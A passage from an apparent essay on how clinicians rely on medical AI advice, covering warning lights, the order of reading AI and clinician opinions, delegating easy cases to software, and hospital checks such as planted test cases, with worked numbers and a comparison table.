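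A simple example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors, and a physician without traffic lights would catch 40. With the lights, the physician checks flagged advice carefully and catches 70% of the errors there, but relaxes when the light is green and catches only 10%. If the raters share *s* of the 100 errors and give those a green light, the physician catches

0.7 × (100 − *s*) + 0.1 × *s* = 70 − 0.6*s*

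With no shared errors, the physician catches 70. With 50 shared errors, the lights make no difference, and with more than 50 they do harm. The trial's planted errors probably put *s* near zero, so its result is likely close to the best case.

Warnings would also be less useful in practice than in the trial, because real advice is wrong less often. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of red lights are justified. If only 5% are wrong, about 30% of red lights are justified, and clinicians may start to dismiss them, as they do with sepsis alerts.

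The advising model's stated confidence can't easily replace outside raters. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with AI systems that gave a confidence score with each answer. When the people and the AI disagreed, the score predicted who was right little better than chance.

Showing uncertainty can save time, however. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on MRI scans. When the software also showed how uncertain it was, reviews took an average of 38.6 seconds instead of 45.2, and average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. This increase does not establish that trust was better calibrated, which would require trust to rise for good outlines and fall for bad ones.

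### Reading before or after the AI

A clinician who decides before seeing the AI's answer has an independent opinion to compare with it. Seeing the AI's answer first may lead the clinician to start from it and adjust too little, a bias called anchoring. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, who diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that could set out where its answer differed from the physician's.

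| | AI first (27 physicians) | Physician first (43 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before seeing the AI | Not measured | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians achieved without AI. The three-point difference between the orders could be chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. They were also 57 seconds faster per case. That difference could be chance too, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Over 20 cases, deciding first would take an extra 19 to 31 minutes.

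These results don't show that reading the AI's answer first is a mistake, because GPT-4 alone scored 87% and a physician who anchors on advice this accurate will usually benefit. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Deciding first should protect against over-reliance, but it can make under-reliance worse. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment all gave an opinion first, then changed only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

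The AI can also anchor on the physician's answer. In the physician-first group, participants pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4 listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A second opinion is worth less if the first has influenced it, so software could have the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

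Even an independent AI may do more to confirm opinions than to change them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then looked again with the AI's result. They changed their assessment in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. Some of these changes may have come from looking twice. If the AI has made the same mistake as the radiologist, the extra confidence makes the mistake harder to correct.

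Checking an AI's output takes time, whatever the order of work. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. The clinicians assessed patients with and without a tool that charts a patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it. The study did not vary the order of work. With the tool, clinicians found the work less demanding and felt more confident, but they were about as accurate as without it. Senior clinicians took slightly longer with the tool, apparently because they examined more of the data behind its output. Accountability seems to require this kind of checking, but it brought no measurable gain in accuracy in this small study. Because accuracy did not measurably improve, the added confidence would have improved calibration only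 if the clinicians had been underconfident to begin with.

Deciding before seeing the AI's result still helps with accountability because it leaves a record of what the clinician thought without the AI. Mock jurors were less harsh on a radiologist who read the scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. Hospitals can also use such records to measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly. In screening, the safety-net prompts from the German PRAIM study provide such a record with less effort.

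### Letting the AI decide some cases

A hospital could save far more time by letting the AI decide the cases it handles reliably and giving clinicians the rest. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, checking only the 200 difficult ones cuts the radiologist's time from about 83 hours to 17. Errors are also more common among those 200, at 12% instead of 3%, which may help the radiologist stay alert.

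Nobody reviews the software's answers for the other 800 scans, so it is no longer assistive for those cases. The hospital needs a way to pick out those scans beforehand and strong evidence that the software seldom gets them wrong. Agreement among a model's repeated answers is not enough to identify safe cases. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small LLM answered medical examination questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%).

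Wang and colleagues looked for better signs that an answer is reliable. They measured whether the reasons in the eight answers were compatible, then showed the model documents with arguments against its answer. Across various sets of questions, the model abandoned 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones. An answer the model abandons is therefore more likely to be wrong than one it keeps, although it kept most of its wrong answers too.

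They combined these signs into a score, so that the system answered only questions that scored above a cut-off and passed on the rest. To set the cut-off, they chose a maximum error rate and tested the system on questions with known answers. They accepted a cut-off only if its test results would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above the maximum. With the maximum set at 15%, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong.

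A hospital would want a much lower maximum error rate, so it would need many more test cases. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 cases. If there were one error, the hospital would need 473 cases. In the example, the system made six errors on the 800 easier scans, a rate of 0.75%, but a system with a true error rate of 1% would make six or fewer errors about 31% of the time. So even these 800 scans would not establish that the error rate was below 1%.

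The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the test cases. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an updated model can invalidate it.

The hospital also has to notice when to take cases back from the AI. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, teams could let an AI teammate answer by itself or silence it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing their AI, but 73% of these decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had lost points. A similar delay in a hospital would put patients at risk, so it would be safer to decide in advance what error rate will end the arrangement. Whoever runs the arrangement must also answer for its mistakes, because no clinician reviews the cases.

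### Checks by the hospital

Doctors seldom repeat a blood test to check the result. They rely on it because the laboratory regularly tests its machines on samples with known values. A hospital could give clinicians similar grounds for relying on AI.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) favour expert certification over after-the-fact explanations of opaque systems. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify how well it performs. Users could then rely on the system without understanding how it works. Their argument is close to Durán and Jongsma's, but they make it clearer that somebody has to keep producing the evidence.

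The hospital would start by testing the software on its own past patients, as the Danish hospital did. Such a test finds problems that national approval can miss, but it needs many cases of the disease as well as many patients. The Danish test included only 63 bleeds. The software found 87% of them, but its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 77% and 93%.

Once the software is in use, the hospital would compare the AI's answers, the clinicians' answers and what happened to the patients. The rates at which clinicians agree with or override the AI mean little until the hospital knows who was right. It would also have to include a random sample of cases in which the clinician and AI agreed, or it would miss errors that both made. It should also compare patients who received the same treatment, because in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, physicians' treatment decisions made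 a worthless AI look accurate.

Real AI errors may be too rare to show whether a particular clinician would catch one. A hospital could therefore add old cases with known answers to the reading list, some with wrong AI advice. Suppose a radiologist reads 20,000 scans a year, and one in 200 is a test case with wrong advice. These 100 cases take up 0.5% of the reading time. If the radiologist catches 80 of the errors, the true rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. Ordinary records seldom provide such a direct estimate of *r*, the chance of a right answer when the AI is wrong.

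Planted cases might also keep radiologists alert by making errors less rare. The hospital would have to tell radiologists that it runs such tests, reveal each one promptly, and keep test results out of patients' files. It would also need realistic errors, since a radiologist who catches obvious mistakes may still miss the ones the software really makes.

If good checks show that the software has been reliable for this kind of patient in this hospital, and someone is monitoring it for changes, a clinician can defend relying on an unchecked output much as a doctor defends relying on a laboratory result. This is a better defence than saying the software is usually right, but it applies only within the conditions the hospital tested. A clinician would still be at fault for using the software on children when the hospital had tested it only on adults, or for ignoring an obvious contradiction.

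The hospital would be accountable for the checks. It should name a person or committee with the authority to switch off the software, and keep results that a patient's lawyer or a regulator could examine. The vendor would have to report changes to the software, because old tests may not apply to a new version. These duties would not automatically protect the clinician from a malpractice claim.

The table compares the measures. The effects come from different tasks and are not directly comparable.

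| Measure | Main evidence | Effect | Cost | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Trial with 457 clinicians, plus smaller experiments | Recovered about 2 of 11 points lost to a biased AI, possibly by chance; up to 4.7 points gained elsewhere | Time to interpret each map | Gives the clinician something to cite, which may be misleading |
| Written reasons | Experiment with 101 radiologists | 7.2 points over a bare diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning; more errors followed with ranked lists | About half a minute of reading per case | Helps only if the clinician can check the reasons |
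| Citations | 46 physicians, no comparison without citations | More right advice accepted, but less resistance to wrong advice that seemed supported | Time to read the sources | Leaves a source that others can check |
| Case warnings | Randomised trial with 72 physicians | 7.6 points gained with planted errors; probably less with errors the raters share | Little reading, plus time to check flagged cases | Makes ignoring a warning harder to defend |
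| Deciding before seeing the AI | Randomised trial with 70 physicians | No clear overall difference from seeing the AI first | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case | Records the clinician's own opinion |
| Letting the AI decide some cases | Tests on examination questions, and worked examples | Errors fell from 13.4% to 9.0% on the questions answered | Saves review time, but needs hundreds or thousands of local test cases | Moves responsibility to the hospital and vendor |
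| Hospital checks | Local tests of products; little direct evidence on clinicians' reliance | Can reveal poor performance and weak checking | Staff time, follow-up of patients and about 0.5% of reading time for planted cases | Gives clinicians grounds for reliance, and makes the hospital answer for the checks |
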